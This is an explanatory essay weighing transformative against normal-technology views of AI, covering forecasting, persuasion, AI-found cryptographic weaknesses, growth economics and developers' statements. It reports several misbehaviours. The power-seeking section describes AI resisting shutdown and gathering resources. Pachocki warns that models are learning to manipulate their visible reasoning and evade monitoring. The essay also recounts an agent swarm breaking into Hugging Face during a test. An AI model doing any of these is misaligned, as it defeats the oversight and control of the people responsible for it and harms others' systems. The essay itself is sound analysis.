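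One reader on the forum LessWrong, in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, doubts that anyone can be confident that most of these bottlenecks cannot be avoided. That doubt is fair. Amodei partly agrees, since he expects the bottlenecks to ease over time, but the two disagree about how fast.

### Chaos and the limits of foresight

Intrinsic complexity looks like the hardest factor to get around, because small errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, and forecasts are currently useful for 10 days before the error grows too large. Measurements a thousand times as precise would make the initial error a thousand times smaller, but the error would grow back to its old starting size after about ten doublings, or 20 days. The forecast would therefore be useful for about 30 days instead of 10.

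| Gain in precision | Useful forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 10 days |
| 1,000-fold | 30 days |
| 1,000,000-fold | 50 days |
| 1,000,000,000-fold | 70 days |

Each further 20 days of forecast requires measurements a thousand times more precise. Real weather is probably even harder to predict. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that very small errors grow faster than large ones. If so, no improvement in measurement can extend forecasts beyond a certain date. If politics and markets behave in a similar way, a superintelligence could not know in January how its plan would turn out in December.

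Power doesn't always require long-range forecasts, however. A driver can't predict the traffic an hour ahead but gets across town by reacting to each car as it appears. An agent can steer a system it can't predict if it notices changes quickly and corrects its course often.

A small advantage may also be enough to win a contest. Neither player in a chess game can calculate to the end, and the one who sees a little further usually wins. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly warn against drawing lessons from games, because a chess player knows the rules and can see the whole board. But relative advantage also matters in lawsuits, elections and wars. Chaos and the speed of light constrain both sides, so they limit what anyone can achieve more than they protect one side from the other.

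Amodei's fourth factor is also less reliable as a protection against harm than as a limit on progress. He writes that an AI with good values would not want to break laws or harm people to reach its goals, but he acknowledges that this would not restrain a system or an owner without such values.

### Forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor made their position testable by naming two skills in which they think people already perform close to the limit of what is possible. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

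They base the first prediction on what they call irreducible error. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability someone gave and what happened, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. If an event really has a probability p, and a forecaster says q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The first part is the irreducible error. If the true probability is 70%, a perfect forecaster still expects a score of 0.21 and one who says 60% expects 0.22, so the second forecaster could improve by only 0.01.

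The AI Futures Project accepts that such a floor exists, but sees no reason to think human skill lies just above it. Before the psychologist Philip Tetlock began testing forecasters in the 1980s, professional pundits might have looked like the limit. He then found "superforecasters", who did better, and later teams and aggregation methods did better still. The project compares believing in a human ceiling to seeing the fastest sprinter run at 25 miles an hour and concluding that nothing can go faster. This history shows that earlier ceilings were false, but not how much room is left. The project also concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example.

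In tests so far, people have forecast more accurately than language models, but the gap is shrinking. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters scored 0.081 on its ForecastBench test and the best language model scored 0.101, where lower scores are better. Based on the trend, it expected models to match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. Matching them would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who claimed that AI would not meaningfully outperform teams of people. Many of the test's questions also concern economic or weather statistics rather than geopolitics.

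A small difference in score can still be worth a lot of money. Suppose the event has a true probability of 70%, but everyone else thinks it is 60%. A contract that pays a dollar if the event happens would sell for about 60 cents, and someone who knew the true probability would earn an average of 10 cents on each, a return of about 17%. A fund that could do this every week would soon be rich, even though its Brier score was barely better than its rivals'. The floor also depends on what the forecaster knows. An event that looks like a coin toss to an outsider may be nearly certain to someone who has read the right documents, and AI can read far more documents than any team.

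Narayanan and Kapoor object that participants in most persuasion experiments have too little at stake. In a Google DeepMind study, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, and others were asked to give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly. Such results provide little evidence about whether AI could persuade someone to do something dangerous.

*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) compared how well Claude 3.5 Sonnet and people could sway quiz-takers by chat. The quiz-takers were paid for correct answers, and the human persuaders earned a bonus if they succeeded. The persuaders argued sometimes for the right answer and sometimes for a wrong one. Quiz-takers gave the answer the model argued for about 68% of the time and the answer the human argued for about 60% of the time. When the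 model argued for wrong answers, quiz-takers earned less, so it led them to act against their interests. But the sums were small, and the human persuaders were ordinary participants rather than trained salespeople or fraudsters.

A much larger experiment suggests that model size adds only a little to persuasiveness. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Special training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better instructions raised it by up to 27%. Both had more effect than using a larger model or tailoring arguments to the individual. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

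The critique *AI is Not Normal Technology* says the two predictions, about forecasting and persuasion, are already false or soon will be. That was premature for forecasting, at least on the 2025 figures. The case is stronger for persuasion, but nobody has shown that AI beats skilled professionals at persuading people to make a serious sacrifice.

A limit on how persuasive one conversation can be would not limit a model's power, because the model could hold many conversations at once. A model only as persuasive as an average canvasser could talk to ten million voters in an evening. Its influence would then depend on whether people listen, and they may stop listening once they know that everyone is using such models.

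### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Cryptography is almost the reverse of weather forecasting, because a new mathematical idea can defeat a code without any additional computing power. The codes that protect bank logins and private messages depend on the belief that breaking them would take too long, which cryptographers hold mainly because others have tried hard and failed. Suppose that breaking a code takes 2^128 steps and that an attacker's computers can do a billion billion steps a second. The attack would take about 11 trillion years. A hypothetical shortcut that reduced the work to 2^64 steps would cut the time to 18 seconds, which no realistic number of extra chips could do.

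Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December 2026 that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and they withheld their methods.

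The companies had told the US government about the weaknesses first, and it had already acted. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) urged the operators of the most sensitive classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. This newer cryptography is designed to withstand future quantum computers, and the companies say the weaknesses do not affect the US standards for it. The NSA told operators to isolate and monitor any system they couldn't fix at once, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Edoardo Persichetti, who has researched mathematical cryptography, called such a warning "quite rare" in an interview for Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (2026).

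It is hard to tell how serious the weaknesses are. The NSA called the discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat", but a joint statement it issued with two other agencies the same day denied any "immediate and widespread threat". Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, writes that the government has not named the algorithms and that, as he understands it, the experts who know are sworn to secrecy. Experts quoted by Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, saw no evidence on 3 December that AI had cracked modern encryption. That is compatible with the companies' later announcement, because a weakness may make an attack easier but still impractical.

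Some early coverage confused these findings with research on lattice cryptography that Anthropic had published on 30 November. The companies say the two are unrelated. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a smaller precedent from July. Company researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a post-quantum digital signature scheme, and to find a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither result affected any system in use.

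The December case is good evidence for one part of the argument from intelligence to power. The models had no army, office or laboratory, but a government changed its plans within months because of what they helped to find. Anthropic and OpenAI also brought forward their own switch to the new codes, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

But the governments were already planning this switch because of quantum computers, so the discoveries only hastened the decision. The NSA also reacted because it had reason to believe the two companies. The same message from an unknown sender might have gone unread, which is Kapoor's point about institutions. Cryptography is also one of the few defences that a good idea alone can defeat.

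The institutional delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe usually limit what a new technology can do, but when the technology finds weaknesses, they give an attacker more time to use them. Replacing codes takes years. Britain's timetable allows large organisations until 2035, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, and some devices will need new hardware. The new codes also can't protect messages that spies have already copied and stored to decrypt later.

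### Being able to gain power and wanting it

The power in this case went to people. Researchers at two companies found the weaknesses with the help of AI and chose to report them. A hostile government with the same models could have kept the weaknesses secret and used them to read other countries' mail. Neither choice depended on the models' goals. The hopeful version of the transformative view requires only that AI be capable enough, as does the fear that a small group will use AI to dominate everyone else. The fear that AI itself will take control also requires that some systems would seek power that nobody meant them to have.

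The usual argument for that claim is instrumental convergence, which Steve Omohundro set out in 2008 and Bostrom later developed. Very different final goals call for some of the same means. A system that wants to cure cancer and one that wants to win at chess would both do better with more computers and more money, and neither could succeed if someone switched it off. So a system might resist shutdown or gather resources without hating people or valuing power for its own sake. The argument shows that power would be useful to an agent that pursues a large goal persistently and cares little about side effects. It doesn't show that training produces such agents. A system that handles one limited request and then stops has little use for more power, and one that gives weight to people's instructions has a reason not to seek it. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi's *AI as Social Technology* (Knight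 First Amendment Institute, 2026) goes further and calls it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. That is hard to defend on purely conceptual grounds, because developers now train models to pursue tasks for days with little supervision. Researchers have to test the models to find out whether such training also produces a tendency to seek power.

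## Whether cheap intellectual work would transform the economy

AI could transform society by doing a large share of the world's work at low cost, even if no one used it to seize control. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews the case that this would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. The paper calls growth explosive if a year's output is more than 30% above the highest level of any earlier year. At 30% a year, the economy doubles in a little over two and a half years. Charles Jones's *AI and Our Economic Future* puts US growth at close to 2% a year for the past 150 years, a rate at which doubling takes 35 years.

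### Why growth could feed on itself

Firms can spend their profits on more machines, but the workforce grows slowly, and extra machines add less and less when there are too few people to run them. AI that could do everything a worker does would remove this limit. Extra output would pay for more AI workers, which would raise output further.

Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the hardware for one AI worker would cost about $15,000, based on 2023 chip prices and a rough estimate of how much computation a human brain performs. Suppose each AI worker earns its owner $30,000 a year, and the owner spends a fifth of that on more of them (both figures are invented). Each worker then pays for 0.4 of another every year, so their number grows 40% a year. In Erdil and Besiroglu's own model, which also includes ordinary machinery, growth reaches 30% if the economy invests about a fifth of its output,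 as Western countries have done in the past.

The result depends heavily on the cost of hardware. If the brain performs ten times more computation than assumed, which some estimates allow, an AI worker would cost $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. But chip prices were halving about every two and a half years, and at that pace a tenfold difference would disappear in about eight years. The calculation also assumes that the software is as efficient as the brain, and it ignores the cost of robots.

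Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, work through what happens when automation is complete. If machines do every task in producing goods, output is the stock of machines multiplied by their productivity, A. Suppose the economy reinvests a share s of its output and A grows at a rate g. Then, ignoring wear and tear,

growth rate of output = g + s × A

Output grows 8% a year if the economy invests 20% of output, a dollar's worth of machines produces 30 cents a year, and technology improves by 2% a year. Once technology has doubled, output grows 14% a year, and the growth rate keeps rising. If machines also do all the research, output in the model becomes infinite at a finite date, unless new ideas get harder to find too quickly.

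That condition is easier to meet for a whole economy than for AI software alone. Erdil and Besiroglu put r, the returns to research, at about 0.32 for the US economy, far below the threshold of 1 for software that improves itself on a fixed stock of chips. But in a fully automated economy, output also buys more workers and machines. If doubling the workers and machines would double output, their contribution of 1 is added to r. The sum is then about 1.32, which is above the threshold, so growth accelerates.

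Erdil and Besiroglu think the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of this century are about even. They warn against confidence in that figure because it depends on applying growth models far outside the conditions economists have tested. Someone could accept their estimate and still doubt that the change will come within a few decades.

### Acemoglu's calculation

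Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, reached a very different result in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied the share of tasks that AI will affect by the average cost saving on them. In his calculation, as set out in MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, tasks worth 20% of GDP are exposed to AI, and firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. AI saves 27% of the labour cost of each automated task, and labour accounts for a little over half of total costs, so the overall saving per task is 14.4%.

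0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066

Total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and machinery, therefore rises by about 0.7% over ten years.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put larger numbers into the same formula in 2024 and got a gain ten times as large. In September 2026, Korinek, Jones and colleagues used a similar approach in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* for three scenarios running to 2030. Their paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, so it is partly a developer's view of its own product. The last row of the table shows a hypothetical case in which AI affects half of all tasks and halves their cost.

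| Inputs | Share of tasks | Productivity gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 4.6% | 0.7% in ten years | 0.07% |
| Aghion and Bunel | 30% | 6.8% in ten years | 0.7% |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 4% | 0.7% in six years | 0.1% |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 12% | 3.1% in six years | 0.5% |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 30% | 13.4% in six years | 2.1% |
| Illustration | 50% | 25% in ten years | 2.2% |

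The illustrative gain would roughly double the growth rate of the US economy. The estimate of the gain is slightly too low because the formula is an approximation that works best for small changes. If half of all costs fell by half, total costs would fall by a quarter, so the same spending would buy a third more.

Even that is far from explosive growth. Ten years of growth at 30% would multiply output about 14-fold, and to do this through cost savings alone, AI would have to cut the cost of almost everything by 93%. Acemoglu and those who expect explosive growth therefore agree on the arithmetic but disagree about how much work AI will take over, how cheaply it will do it, and whether to count the new ideas it might produce.

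Acemoglu's formula mostly leaves out new ideas, since it measures the gain from doing existing tasks more cheaply. The forum post *Contra Acemoglu on AI* calls this the paper's biggest problem, because research may be the most important way for AI to affect the economy. Its author thinks that AI could double productivity growth just by letting more fields of research use computing power. The criticism is fair, since the paper is about AI's effect on the whole economy, but it matters less over Acemoglu's ten years than over thirty, because discoveries take time to become products.

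Acemoglu's inputs are also out of date. They come from studies of models available around 2023, and AI can now do far more than those models could, including a good share of paid freelance projects. His figure of 4.6% of tasks is much too low as an estimate of what AI can do, though it could still turn out to be close to the share for which firms actually use AI by 2034.

Most published forecasts lie between the extremes. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists estimates that AI would add 1.5 percentage points a year to growth, from Goldman Sachs, and 2.8 points, from Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek. In the 2026 survey *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median economist, AI company employee, policy researcher, skilled forecaster and member of the public all expected US growth of about 2.5% a year, compared with 2% in typical official medium-run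 forecasts. *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026) reports that experts expected growth at levels not seen since the Second World War in the fastest scenarios of AI progress.

In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, GDP is 32% larger by 2030 than it would be without AI, and unemployment is nearly 12%, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). Growth reaches roughly 15% a year, more than seven times its current pace. That is about half the rate that Erdil and Besiroglu call explosive, but it would still be a bigger shock than technology has caused in any rich country.

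### Weak links and Baumol's effect

The strongest economic argument against explosive growth applies the bottleneck rule to a whole economy. Suppose a household spends half its money on things AI can supply, such as software and tax advice, and half on things AI can't, such as haircuts and plumbing. Suppose also that it always buys the two in the same proportions by quantity. If AI makes the first half 100 times cheaper, the household can afford about twice as much of everything. Haircuts and plumbing then take up 99% of its spending, so a further tenfold fall in the price of software and tax advice would save it less than 1% of that spending.

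Economists call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". William Baumol described their effect on spending in 1967. Sectors that improve quickly become cheap and shrink as a share of the economy, so the sectors that hardly improve come to dominate costs. Farming, for example, became far more productive and now makes up a tiny part of GDP.

Aghion and colleagues note that computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, while economic growth has not accelerated and may even have slowed. This is good evidence that an enormous improvement in one input doesn't guarantee fast growth. It is weaker evidence about AI, because for most of that time computers could do only a narrow range of tasks.

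How much weak links matter depends on how many there are and how hard it is to do without them. Suppose AI can do all but a fraction f of tasks in unlimited quantity, and everyone moves to the tasks that remain. Erdil and Besiroglu show that output then rises by a factor of

f^((1−ρ)/ρ)

As with thinking and experiments in AI research, a more negative ρ means worse bottlenecks.

| Tasks AI cannot do | ρ = −0.5 | ρ = −1 | ρ = −2 |
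|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8-fold | 4-fold | 3-fold |
| 25% | 64-fold | 16-fold | 8-fold |
| 10% | 1,000-fold | 100-fold | 32-fold |

A decade of explosive growth would require output to rise 14-fold. Every value in the table is high enough if people still have to do a tenth of all tasks, but none is if they have to do half. Estimates of how easily machines replace labour in the US economy put ρ between about −1.2 and −0.14, which favours the larger numbers. But those estimates are based on past machines, and nobody knows how well they apply to AI.

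The assumption of unlimited AI work also inflates the figures in the table. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if AI never supplies more than nine times as much work as people now put into each task, output can rise only about tenfold, even with full automation. They estimated that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have simulated at most 100 million workers.

The speed of automation matters as much as its extent. A 100-fold rise in output requires growth of 30% a year if it happens over 17 years, but only about 6% a year over 80. Aghion and colleagues simulate an even slower case, in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. The economy gets ever closer to full automation, yet output grows at a steady rate of about 2% a year. Workers still earn around two thirds of all income, because the few tasks left to them are essential and expensive.

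If machines took over tasks at a constant rate instead, say 1% of the original tasks every year, growth would start slowly and become very fast near the end, as the last bottlenecks disappeared. The latest models still differ on whether automation can overcome such bottlenecks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises one by Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which weak links hold growth back, whereas Davidson and colleagues find that fast enough automation can overcome them.

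Physical work is the most likely weak link for AI that mainly does mental work. Aghion and colleagues consider a superintelligence that is unlimited at mental tasks in an economy that also needs physical ones. Its direct effect on output might be modest, but it could have a much larger effect by inventing better ways to do physical work, such as cheap robots. Laws of nature could prevent such improvements, just as they limit the efficiency of a power station.

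Natural resources leave more room for growth. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times the energy people use, and that built-up areas cover only about 1.5% of habitable land. They conclude that these limits would allow output to grow at least 100-fold. Their calculation shows that physics would permit this growth, but gives little indication of how quickly people could build the necessary power stations.

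GDP may also be the wrong measure of transformation. Coey (2025) argues that stagnating growth is compatible with radical change across much of the economy and a large rise in living standards. If medical advice, teaching and legal help cost almost nothing, people's lives could change a great deal even if services such as plumbing and care made up most of measured GDP. Baumol's effect is therefore a better argument against explosive growth than against the transformative view as a whole.

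### How quickly the economy could absorb AI

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's economic effects will be slow, mostly because of the steps between a capable model and a changed economy. They divide this path into four stages, each with its own limits on speed.

| Stage | What happens | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop more capable models | Experiments, chips and data |
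| Innovation | Companies turn models into products | Making products safe and reliable in real use |
| Adoption | People and firms start using the products | Time to learn, legal liability, rules about who may do a job |
| Diffusion | Organisations, habits and laws adapt | Redesigning work, retraining staff, passing legislation |

Safety limits on AI are strictest where mistakes can kill. One example is a widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of sepsis cases when hospitals used it. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in some cases it only repeated what the doctor already suspected. Hospitals have good reason to test such tools slowly, even if the models improve quickly.

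Those who expect organisations to limit the gains from AI use electricity as their model. Rinehart (2026) told the US Senate's banking committee that American factories began switching to electric power in the 1890s, but that electricity overtook steam only around 1920 and the change was not complete until the 1940s. At first, many owners replaced a central steam engine with a large electric motor. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. Firms that use AI only to write the same reports faster may be at the first of these stages.

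People who expect faster change reply that AI has already spread unusually quickly. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025, three years after ChatGPT appeared. About 18% of firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, and the rate had risen by 68% in the 12 months to September. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* summarises a survey of nearly 6,000 senior managers in four countries, 69% of whom said their business used AI. The figures for firms differ partly because the surveys cover different kinds of firm and ask different questions.

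AI reaches anyone with an internet connection, whereas factories had to wait for power lines and new buildings before they could use electricity. But a firm counts as an adopter even if its staff only use AI to tidy emails. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed American executives for *AI, Productivity, and Work* and found adoption widespread but shallow. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), likewise found that most firms don't use AI very intensively, or at all.

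Mint's *The AI productivity boom is not here (yet)* lists three quantities that determine AI's effect on productivity: how many people use it, how intensively they use it, and how much it helps with each task. Suppose 41% of workers use AI for 5% of their hours and save a fifth of the time in those hours (the last two figures are invented). The total saving is 0.41 × 0.05 × 0.2, or about 0.4% of working time. If every worker used AI, the saving would still be only 1%. Most of the potential lies in more intensive use and more help with each task, which depend on better models and reorganised work.

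AI could speed up the reorganisation too. It can write the software that connects it to a firm's records, and an agent that works through email and shared documents needs no new building. New firms can also organise themselves around AI from the start and take customers from slower rivals. This reply is convincing for software and other digital work, where mistakes are usually easy to fix. AI developers face few of the later delays, which is why their research has changed so quickly.

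The argument is less convincing where the law requires a licensed person or a physical trial. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such requirements would last, because the economic rewards for removing them would be so large. They note that England banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, and that smugglers defeated the bans. But those bans kept useful technology from people who wanted it. Rules with public support may last much longer, and many patients want a doctor to remain responsible for their treatment.

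### What the economic data show so far

Spending on AI is already large enough to affect the whole US economy. Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, puts investment in data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, a larger share than the telecoms boom of the late 1990s reached. Using the Federal Reserve's economic model, he estimates that the building boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026, or about 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices.

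The effect is much smaller than the spending because most of the equipment is imported, and GDP counts only what a country produces itself. The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* gives the example of a shop that buys a Chinese sofa for $500 and sells it for $1,000, which adds about $500 to US GDP. Furman assumes that 75% of the additional data-centre investment is imported. Estimates of AI's share of US growth in 2025 have ranged from 92% to "basically zero", largely because economists treat these imports differently. Gulf News' *IMF says AI could transform economic policy* reports a middle estimate from the International Monetary Fund that AI investment added half a percentage point to growth.

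Investment figures mainly show what investors expect. A boom in data centres would raise GDP for a while even if the models they run were useless. Developers' revenues are better evidence, because customers pay for something they can use now. OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $50 billion is remarkable for such a young business, but it equals only about 0.16% of US GDP, and some of it comes from other countries. The value to customers could be several times what they pay and still be hard to see in national statistics.

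Productivity figures should eventually show whether AI lets people produce more. Furman sees signs of a small gain but calls them "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues also find small effects so far, and attribute most of the recent rise in productivity growth to causes that predate generative AI. They still expect large and lasting effects.

Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist who co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI, thinks the gains have already arrived. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* reports his estimate that US productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, almost twice the average of the previous decade. He explains the timing with a "J-curve", in which measured productivity first falls while firms spend time and money reorganising, and the benefits appear later. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas came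 round to a similar view in March 2026, after a large upward revision to the official data.

Other economists read the same period differently. Mint cites an estimate of 1.9% productivity growth for 2025, slightly below the long-run average, and notes that tighter immigration policy may have raised average productivity by removing workers from low-productivity sectors. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that the apparent boom disappears once the data are adjusted for the business cycle. Brynjolfsson's J-curve explanation is plausible but hard to disprove early on, because it predicts weak figures at first and strong ones later.

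These figures are little help in deciding between the transformative view and the normal-technology view. The estimates for 2025 differ by 0.8 percentage points, which is more than AI adds to annual productivity growth in Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario (about 0.1 points) or their substantial one (0.5 points). Only the effect in their extreme scenario, about 2.1 points a year, would stand out clearly.

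Both views also predict small effects at this stage. Narayanan and Kapoor expect them because diffusion takes decades. People who hold the transformative view expect them because AI still can't do many of the tasks that matter, and because weak links keep growth slow until late in the process. To use invented figures, suppose the chance of seeing effects as small as today's is 90% under the normal-technology view and 70% under the transformative view. Someone who initially thought the two views equally likely should then lower their probability for the transformative view only from 50% to about 44%.

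Productivity growth of 5% a year, sustained for several years, would be much stronger evidence for the transformative view, because it would be about two and a half times the long-run US average and very hard to explain if AI were spreading only as fast as electricity did. Weak growth would be strong evidence against it only if it continued for years after AI had become able to do most jobs, and by then the important decisions about AI might already have been made.

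## What leading developers have said

In the autumn of 2024, Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, each published an essay mostly about the benefits of AI. Two years later both were calling for slower progress, with support from Elon Musk, who runs xAI, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind.

They had expressed such fears before. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis had signed a statement in May 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and Musk had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause. But in 2026, the leaders of the top two companies said the industry, including their own firms, was moving too fast.

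Developers' statements about the future fall into five kinds: forecasts, conditional claims, goals, warnings and legal disclosures. A forecast with a date can turn out wrong. A conditional claim is about what would follow if, say, progress continued at its current pace. A company can miss a goal without having said anything false. A warning that something could happen is hard to refute, because it can be right even if the bad outcome never occurs. In its legal disclosures, a company selling shares to the public is liable under American law for misleading statements and for leaving out important risks.

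### Forecasts with dates

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei described "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work alone for days or weeks. He called a large population of such systems a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In most of the essay, he assumes that it exists and considers what the following five to ten years would bring. He rejected both the idea that the world would change within days and the idea that such AI would add very little.

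In January 2026, Amodei repeated the forecast in *The Adolescence of Technology*, writing that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, though possibly considerably further out. The essay also includes a thought experiment, not a prediction, in which 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appear around 2027.

By September, Amodei's wording had changed slightly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He was now counting those years from the present, rather than from the arrival of powerful AI as he had in 2024. He seems to think powerful AI is very close, although he said only that AI "could" achieve this.

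In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. He expected people to experience the change as gradual, and said that "the singularity happens bit by bit" (quoted in TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*). According to Xony's *Sam Altman on Singularity*, he also forecast AI that would find new insights by 2026 and robots that would work in the real world, possibly by 2027.

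Hassabis told the Guardian in August 2025 that AI would be ten times as big as the Industrial Revolution and perhaps ten times as fast. This is almost exactly the transformative view. He gave more cautious dates than Musk did when both spoke at Davos in January 2026.

| Who and when | What he expected | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, September 2024 | Superintelligence, possibly | "A few thousand days" |
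| Amodei, October 2024 | Powerful AI | 2026 at the earliest, perhaps much later |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Powerful AI | One to two years at the earliest, perhaps much later |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | AGI | 50% chance by the end of the decade |
| Musk, January 2026 | AI smarter than any one person | The end of 2026 or 2027 |
| Musk, January 2026 | AI smarter than all people together | 2030 or 2031 |

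Three thousand days from September 2024 would end in late 2032, so all these dates fall within about a decade. But the forecasts are about different things. Hassabis means a system with all the cognitive abilities people have, and he has said it may take one or two more breakthroughs. Amodei's powerful AI could lack some human abilities, so they could disagree about the date while expecting much the same progress. Only Hassabis gave a probability for his date, which makes his forecast the easiest to score, though a single outcome is little evidence for or against a 50% forecast.

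### OpenAI's automated researcher

OpenAI's most specific public statement about timing is a pair of goals that Altman described in an October 2025 livestream. He said it was "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. He called these goals the "core thrust" of the company's research programme.

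On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal and was making strong progress towards the second. Kahn (2026) explains in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that the researcher, unlike the intern, would set its own questions and run experiments with less supervision. That takes research judgement, which agents still lack, so progress on the first goal is a poor guide to when the second will be reached.

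In the same announcement, OpenAI admitted that it did not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement. It hopes automated researchers will help solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. But it wrote that it could not assume safety would keep pace with capability.

OpenAI's chief scientist went further the same day. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalled a night in 2023 when early results on reasoning models convinced him and a colleague that they would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves. Based on internal results, he now has a "strong expectation" that the present speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. He wrote that if AI development stays on its current path, the next few years will probably bring jumps in capability at least as large as recent ones, and AI will increasingly drive its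 own development.

Pachocki thinks AI could become very useful or very dangerous by surpassing enough human abilities, even if it doesn't match people at everything. Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI also allows for this.

OpenAI relies heavily on reading the reasoning that its models write out before they answer, to check whether they are planning something they shouldn't. Pachocki based his warning on this check becoming less reliable. He said models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing any of it down. He concluded that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, and said he expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

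### Amodei's call to slow down

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei showed little interest in slowing down. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thezvi read the essay as a commitment to keep racing, on the grounds that others would go ahead regardless. In June, Amodei worried in *Policy on the AI Exponential* about how slowly politics moves, comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello.

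In mid-September Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", and gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei thought a more capable swarm that was no better aligned could do catastrophic damage. He worried that in six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

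Amodei also explained that he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could hardly act in the world or deceive anyone. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what goes wrong, so extra time would now be useful. He estimated that even another year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk.

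He proposed three steps:

- Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this step at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China, as far as anyone can verify it.

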